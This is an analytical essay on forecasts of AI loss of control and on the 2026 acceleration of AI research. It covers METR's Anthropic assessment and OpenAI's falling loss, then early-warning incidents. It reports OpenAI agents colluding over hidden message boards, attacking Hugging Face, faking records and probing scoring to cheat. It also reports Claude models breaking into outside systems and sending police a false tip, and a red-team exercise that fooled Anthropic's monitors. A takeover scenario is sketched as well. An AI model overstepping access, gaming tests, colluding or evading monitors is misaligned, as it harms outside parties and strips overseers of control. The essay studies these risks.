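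The disagreement then depends on whether AI can take over AI research. Erdil doesn't expect this to happen soon. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously enough to test it. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

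Those repeats are about as direct a test as anyone has proposed. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers as often as human ones within a year or two, and AI companies speed up while courts and hospitals change little, then capability will have advanced faster than adoption in AI research, where it matters most. If agents in 2029 excel at every checkable task but still can't write a paper that experts want to publish, Kapoor and colleagues will have made the better forecast. The test is less informative about misuse, or about harmful agents that don't need to do original research, which is partly why Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient whatever happens.

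### The missing resistance

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that gradual scenarios tend to leave out people who fight back. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's story for including only feedback that makes things worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

People have resisted technology that threatened their work in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects people who lose work or independence to organise against AI, and those whose living depends on it to organise in its defence. Countries would also diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different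 laws and habits, so a uniform worldwide decline in human control looks unlikely.

Jedlička suggests that upheaval could come before superintelligence does, because people act on what they believe. Customers who think a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could provoke unrest or political change big enough to redirect AI development. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, and it might even prevent the superintelligence that people feared.

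The criticism is fair about tone but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do explain that protest might fail because a state with automated surveillance and policing could stop it early. The machine-breakers are also awkward evidence for Jedlička. They show that people resist, which few would deny, but the looms stayed in use, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

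People who expect a loss of control over months or a few years have less to dispute here, because they also expect conflict. Jedlička even suggests that *AI 2027*, with its arms race between the United States and China, may be closer to reality than the gradual scenarios. They would question the timing, because a labour movement can take decades to build and the public in *AI 2027* has less than three months between the leaked memo and the point of no return.

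One useful test would be how a country responds when AI agents doing an important job cause a serious incident. It might remove them from its electricity grid within six months and keep them out for two years, even though its neighbours have cheaper power. A few cases like that would show that resistance can work quickly and survive competition. If governments instead brought the agents back within weeks, that would favour Kulveit and colleagues' account of the effects of competition. If withdrawals lasted but took five years to arrange, resistance would work, but too slowly for the faster scenarios.

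### Slow dependence and a quick seizure

Chin models sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and observes that AI companies' tests of dangerous abilities typically cover the sudden kind. The distinction is useful for analysis, but both could be stages of one disaster. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, for example, ends with a single attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Christiano's warning that training could produce systems that seek influence, come to dominate their surroundings and then cause sudden breakdowns. Jedlička allows for a long, quiet drift interrupted by unrest, and for takeover attempts while public debate continues.

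A country's dependence on AI lowers the ability an AI would need to seize control. Suppose an AI would need an ability of 100, on some arbitrary scale, to take over a country that still runs its own affairs. The best AI is at 20 and gains 8 points a year, so it would reach 100 in ten years. If the country also hands over enough of its infrastructure each year to lower the requirement by 8 points, the AI would meet the requirement in five years, at 60, without improving any faster.

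Suppose that over twelve years, a country lets AI agents run its ports, then its payments, then its electricity grid. The last engineers who could run the grid by hand retire in year ten. In year twelve, the agents lock out everyone else. The seizure takes an afternoon after twelve years of growing dependence, but the point of no return probably came in year ten, when the engineers left. If somebody raised the alarm in year eight, the government would have two years to train replacements, but would spend them arguing with people who correctly pointed out that the grid had never worked better.

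Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, somewhat like controls on nuclear weapons, and many smaller bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. For the grid, the smaller bodies would probably matter more. An inspector who counted qualified engineers could have spotted the problem in year eight, while a test of the agents' abilities might have shown nothing unusual until year twelve.

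## How fast AI research speeds itself up

If an AI needs another 80 points of ability before it could take over a country and gains 8 points a year, it will take ten years. If better AI also does better AI research, so that each year's gain is 50% larger than the last, it will take less than five. People disagree about how quickly control could be lost mainly because they disagree about how strong this effect is. Until recently they argued mostly from theory, but in November 2026 METR and OpenAI published measurements from inside two of the leading companies.

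### One number for the feedback loop

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth describe the strength of the software feedback loop with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the work done so far makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips can do four times as much. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

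Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes more work, because the researchers have already used the easy ideas. By the definition of r, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

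If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.2 months and the third takes 3 months. The total stays under 20.5 months, however many doublings there are.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32 times better) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times better) | Time to the formula's limit |
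| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16.9 months | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24.1 months | 37.7 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | 27 years | No limit |

At the limit, software would be infinitely good, which is impossible. A physical limit on what a chip can compute would stop the growth first, and r would probably fall as researchers approached it. The 20 and 55 months are therefore best read as times by which growth would already have hit another constraint.

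The formula also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If researchers and experiments matter equally, having twice as much of only one speeds up research by a factor of √2, about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so even an r of 2 gives a steady six months per doubling, and an r of 1.2 gives a slowdown. This probably underestimates the speed of progress, since more efficient software would also reduce the computing power that many experiments need. Still, someone could accept a high r without expecting an explosion.

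Nobody knows r well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence. Researchers usually estimate r with a standard economic model that relates research inputs, such as the number of AI researchers, to outputs, such as how efficiently an algorithm uses computing power. According to the essay, both the data and the models are flawed. Even a modest error in r greatly changes the forecast. A thousandfold improvement would take three years if r is 1.2, but 27 years if r is 0.7.

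### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

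METR's access was unusual but limited. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built to track general AI capabilities. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR summarizes this as Anthropic making as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two. When METR varied the choices in its analysis, the result ranged from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9.

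The figure fell to 1.4 when models from every developer were included. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, making the recent rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a third explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but doubled in speed in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the link between reasoning models and the 2024 speed-up. It finds that the best scores began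 rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers, became important. Hardly anyone credited AI coding agents for that speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

Another sceptical explanation is that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos models in 2026 and otherwise improved at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this could fit the public models but argues that it fails once METR's data on internal models is included. A reader, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and got a good fit with a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old speed. Much of the acceleration therefore remains even if there was a jump. This doesn't answer nostalgebraist, who accepts that Anthropic sped up and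 disputes only the cause.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its multiplier is 1.8 if the contributions add and about 1.7 if they multiply, close to the AI-driven multiplier that Lifland and colleagues calculated.

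Most of the evidence behind the 80% is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's explanation, that the details could help other AI developers move faster, is reasonable. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of what might hold progress back, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic's research sped up, but they have to rely on METR's account of why.

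METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it could soon do so, and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the public had no outside assessment of this until about four months later.

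### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling the researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains step by step why a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger change in how people at Anthropic work. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

Overall progress depends on computing power and software. If computing power grows at its usual rate, software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Software progress depends on researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up software 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speedup. By now researchers have also been using up easy ideas at the faster rate for several months, so Cotra guesses the figure is now about 10. She compares this to a bubble where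 researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done per hour as one.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This agreement deserves limited weight. In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's own research had shown that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated. Anthropic's summary of the survey had also counted one missing answer as a no.

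The volume of code gives a more cautious estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, provided the code is as good as before and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His estimate is only a minimum, so it would be consistent with researchers being three or ten times as productive. By Cotra's arithmetic, three times would be too little to double overall progress.

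Cotra's argument also contains a reason to doubt that the acceleration will last by itself. If the human workforce grows no faster than before while each new idea takes more effort to find, AI must provide an ever larger boost just to keep progress at twice its old speed. She still considers further acceleration a reasonable default because the AI is also improving, and she warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

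### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that pretraining creates the intelligence that other training methods only harness. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record even though competitors can use it to see where OpenAI stands.

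overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2.7 possible next pieces of text. A model with a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 choices, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

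In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on unseen text from OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026, the loss fell by 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

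The timing may have an ordinary explanation. LessWrong user gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in those two years. In gw's account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply a backlog of human ideas and use much larger training runs within a few months. gw doesn't insist that this happened but treats it as the default hypothesis.

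The backlog seems the better explanation of a sharp bend in early 2026, though AI may have helped with the work. In the post, Pachocki expects AI's big contribution to pretraining to come mainly in the future, and considers a rapid series of fundamental advances conceivable as soon as 2027. If the backlog explains most of the bend, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out.

The bend could also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which could distort comparisons if OpenAI didn't correct for it. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole shape is an artefact.

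Loss is a poor guide to total progress. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved greatly through later stages of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December, but he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

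General capability indexes show no bend like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggested a reason the next day, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so a model could predict text much better without gaining as much from thinking longer. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

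### Progress that is harder to measure

METR also tracks AI progress with time horizons. Its researchers record how long people take to complete many tasks, then find the length of task that models can complete. In the original series, that length doubled every four months. The method becomes harder to use as models improve, because researchers need to know how long a person would take on tasks that might last weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. At Anthropic, models now score close to the maximum on more and more benchmarks, which can hide further gains.

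Benchmarks can also overstate what AI can do, because most of their tasks have answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update therefore added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

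Choosing what to study next takes at least as much judgment as designing an evaluation. If models remain bad at it, people will have to keep choosing research directions, and the feedback loop won't be fully automated. But an AI with poor judgment could still speed up research a lot by running a good researcher's experiments in a tenth of the time. METR's result is stronger evidence against full automation today than against the doubling.

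### Forecasts that moved towards 2027

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has repeatedly revised its forecasts. Its milestones include an automated coder, which is AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar because it also replaces the people who decide what to build. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, beats the best human experts at virtually every task.

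| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | Whole team | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
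| 10 November 2026 | Whole team | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The April change came mostly from coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

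By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some faith in time horizons, because nobody could say which horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and extrapolate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if AI makes engineers 3 times as fast as they would be without it, the remainder is 2. After one doubling, the remainder is 4 and engineers are 5 times as fast.

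METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the November revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI puts actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rise in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
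| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra speed each point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

Most of the first four methods still give a date in 2027, which is striking because they don't model AI speeding up its own progress further. However, the five rows are less independent than they appear, because several use data from Anthropic. If Anthropic simply got its boost from reasoning late, straight lines drawn through the past year would all be too steep.

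The February date is the least convincing. In August, even the team's most aggressive model run gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Filtering the model to match METR's estimate therefore means discarding more than 96% of the simulated futures and relying on the unusual ones that remain. It may be better to conclude that something in the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

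Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom Cotra thanks for help with her modelling, was also surprised. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, Mowshowitz reports. Surprises like this should move people towards earlier dates, even if they don't trust anybody's model.

### From AI research to everything else

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes about AI and economics, published an explainer that largely supported METR's findings but later grew uncomfortable with the forecasts people built on them. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. In the AI Futures Model, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything is one more research milestone. People with longer timelines often expect that step to depend on things outside the lab, such as collecting data in other fields.

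An AI researcher can test an idea for a better algorithm in an afternoon, and a computer can score the result. Testing whether a new surgical technique helps patients live longer means operating and then waiting years. Better algorithms would help an AI learn more from each operation but couldn't shorten the wait.

Tadepalli is right that METR's study provides no evidence about this step, and the poor results on judgment tasks somewhat support his doubt. But this step matters less for loss of control than for superintelligence. A system that excels at AI research, hacking and persuasion might be very hard to stop even if it were mediocre at other work, such as surgery. His objection is strongest against forecasts that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

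Tadepalli's other objection is that an increase in the computing power used for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth only in the compute used for training. In Cotra's simple model, quadrupling experiment compute would help software progress exactly as much as quadrupling labour. If Anthropic greatly increased its experiment compute in 2026, that might explain a large part of the acceleration that seems to come from AI. Progress from this source can continue only as fast as a company can obtain chips.

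Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in November, doubts the whole sequence more than Tadepalli does. He gives such an explosion a 20% chance of happening before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it 50% or more. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because Erdil should move from 20% to 50% if he saw one piece of evidence that was four times as likely in a world heading for such an explosion as in one that wasn't.

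### Measurements that could decide it in 2027

The explanations for the acceleration of 2026 imply different results for 2027, if companies publish enough to check.

| Measurement during 2027 | If AI research is speeding itself up | If 2026 was mostly a one-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's rate of progress compared with 2024–2025 | Climbs well above 2 | Stays near 2 or falls |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Keeps falling by 0.16 a year or faster | Slows back towards 0.02 a year |
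| Progress at OpenAI, which already sped up in 2024 | Speeds up a second time | Stays on its present line |
| Software progress when experiment compute is held constant | Stays fast | Drops sharply |

Anthropic's rate of progress will be the hardest of these to interpret. If it is still 2 in October 2027, nostalgebraist's explanation will look more plausible, but Cotra's argument implies that AI would have had to help more and more just to keep it there. A second assessment would need to measure researchers' productivity directly. METR could, for instance, randomly assign similar research tasks to people with and without the newest models and compare how long the tasks take.

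OpenAI's progress is a cleaner test because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of Anthropic. The late arrival of reasoning models could not explain a second speed-up there. A second speed-up would be especially informative if it appeared in general capability as well as in loss, since gw can explain a speed-up in loss with a backlog.

The experiment in the last row would settle the most, but its results are the least likely to become public. A company could give two groups of AI researchers the same number of chips for experiments and give one group ten times as much AI labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, that group should get about 3.2 times as much research done. If it gets hardly any more done, chips are the constraint, and no amount of AI labour will produce an explosion without more chips. The experiment would also help to estimate r, which would otherwise have to be estimated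 from the flawed historical data.

The November forecasts are conditional on no company slowing down on purpose. If progress is slow in 2027, a forecaster would have to check whether the companies had held back before concluding that the sceptics were right.

None of these measurements would resolve Tadepalli's doubt about the step to general ability, though METR's judgment tasks come closer. In November 2026, METR's staff found no use for any evaluation that a model had designed. If a year later they are running AI-designed evaluations because those are better than their own, AI will have improved in at least one kind of judgment, as it did in coding, and Tadepalli's argument will depend more on fields such as surgery, where the data takes years to collect.

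## Whether early warnings are clear enough to act on

If AI research accelerates out of control in 2027, people will have only months to recognise a serious warning and respond to it. Many are counting on a warning shot, a visible AI incident that stops short of catastrophe but frightens people into acting. The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* explains why this hope has grown. Early writers on AI risk often assumed that catastrophe would come too suddenly for any such incident to happen first. That assumption looks weaker now because AI systems are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and developers keep changing them, so a misaligned system could well try something harmful and fail in public.

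Several incidents of roughly this kind happened in 2026, and OpenAI itself called the largest a "warning shot". They make it possible to check how people respond.

### Soares's argument from the pandemic

Nate Soares had argued four years earlier that such incidents would change little. In 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to practise by getting governments to act sensibly on biological risks after COVID-19. An obvious test was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, judged that people had achieved approximately nothing, even though the pandemic had cost trillions of dollars and the research was backed mainly by a handful of scientists who found it exciting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting catastrophe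 is more abstract. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to behave better after an AI warning must explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence.

Readers replied that governments do sometimes act, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and when they helped fix the Y2K computer bug before it did much harm. One commenter suggested that the response depends on whether decision-makers feel personally at risk, whether the harm comes suddenly and whether a remedy is ready. By that account, COVID-19 is only one example of how governments respond.

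Another commenter thought Soares had given up too soon, because campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law. That is a fair defence of governments, but a law that took that long would come too late if control were lost within two or three years.

A warning might also persuade AI companies to slow down without a new law. One reader of Soares's post ran a prediction market that put a 7% chance on a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

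### Why outsiders see only part of a warning

Much of the evidence starts out inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR documented dozens of incidents of AI misbehaviour across the major companies. It also warned that agents inside a company could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, with copies running without the company's permission. This public warning came before July, but in a technical report about systems that few readers could examine.

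Even METR's test inside an AI company produced evidence for both concern and reassurance. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

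Most incidents also have a less alarming explanation, so even a very serious one can be weak evidence about a system's goals. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seeking power for itself, and the model then breaks into a computer it should have left alone. If a power-seeking model would do this 60% of the time and a model that is only trying to get a good test score would do it 40% of the time, the official's estimate should rise only to about 14%.

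Tests meant to settle such questions become harder to interpret once models notice they are being tested. METR (2026) warned in March that this might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same problem among its limitations and acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that a good score is hard to interpret because training may simply have taught models to game the tests.

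Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight traits that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence suggests danger but has serious weaknesses. This was not an estimate of probability. No study's setting earned their top rating for realism. Deception had the broadest support, while the two studies of self-replication had conflicting results.

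Uuk and colleagues expect part of this gap to remain. Responsible researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. The most realistic evidence would therefore come mainly from accidents, such as the one OpenAI had in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack began on 11 July. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. The attack ended by 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

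The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises. A month later, METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the exercises were scored. A mistake in the test had made many agents' exercises impossible. These agents had already found a way to cheat, but they went looking for information about a second check, which they thought might catch them but which OpenAI hadn't set up.

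The reassuring interpretation is that some very persistent agents cheated because the test was faulty. It doesn't require them to have been planning to seize power. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation and summarised it, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

Other findings are harder to dismiss. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had inserted false records, though all the false records it saw were small tests. One agent did refuse to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

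The test's bad design explains why the agents wanted to cheat, but not why hundreds of them helped attack another company to do it. People who deploy agents will keep giving them impossible tasks by mistake. The incident is therefore strong evidence that such agents can cause harm together without a long-term plan, but weak evidence about whether they would try to take over.

METR's investigation also had large gaps. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. METR could not query the main model involved.

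METR had far too much material for people to read in six days on site, so it relied heavily on AI to analyse it, and says that this AI was often unreliable. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5% of the activity. There is no sign that this distorted the findings, but it shows that an investigation can already depend heavily on AI.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

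Anthropic gave two different interpretations of these events. In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, the company called them "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. The models reached real systems because of the configuration error and carried on because they were reckless, but a legislator who had read only the letter would have learned only about the error.

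On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The tip went to the spam folder and apparently did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

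The false tip shows how much depends on whether anyone notices an incident. The table compares it with other cases in which the public learned of a problem late.

| What happened | When | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents used unauthorised message boards in training | From May 2026 | By August |
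| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Later in July |
| Claude sent the police a false tip | July | October |
| AI plausibly sped up Anthropic's research past a warning threshold | By mid-July | November |

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) concerns human misuse rather than loss of control, but the case is relevant to early warnings because the company had the evidence long before anyone else could judge it.

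The incident that became public fastest is the only one in the table whose victim was an outside company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate, and OpenAI would have struggled to keep the attack quiet for long. A dangerous development that harms nobody outside the lab is easier to miss. A two-month delay would use up most of the time between the leaked memo and the point of no return in *AI 2027*.

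### What the incidents led to

Companies responded within weeks. On 28 July, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, 18 days after the attack began. In August, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. Cotra writes that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal tests.

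Amodei also promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. From 15 October, six METR staff had access to nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication of METR's risk analysis. These terms are better than the summer's, but they came three months after the break-in.

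AI staff reacted quickly too. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) records that on 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent a letter asking the US government for a way to pace AI development. Some of them had probably been worried for years, and they may have planned the letter before the break-in. Still, the letter makes the 7% on Soares's page look too low.

Governments took longer and mostly used powers they already had. In late July, Senator Amy Klobuchar announced that she and Senate Majority Leader John Thune would advance an AI bill right after the August recess. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October, according to CBS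 News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

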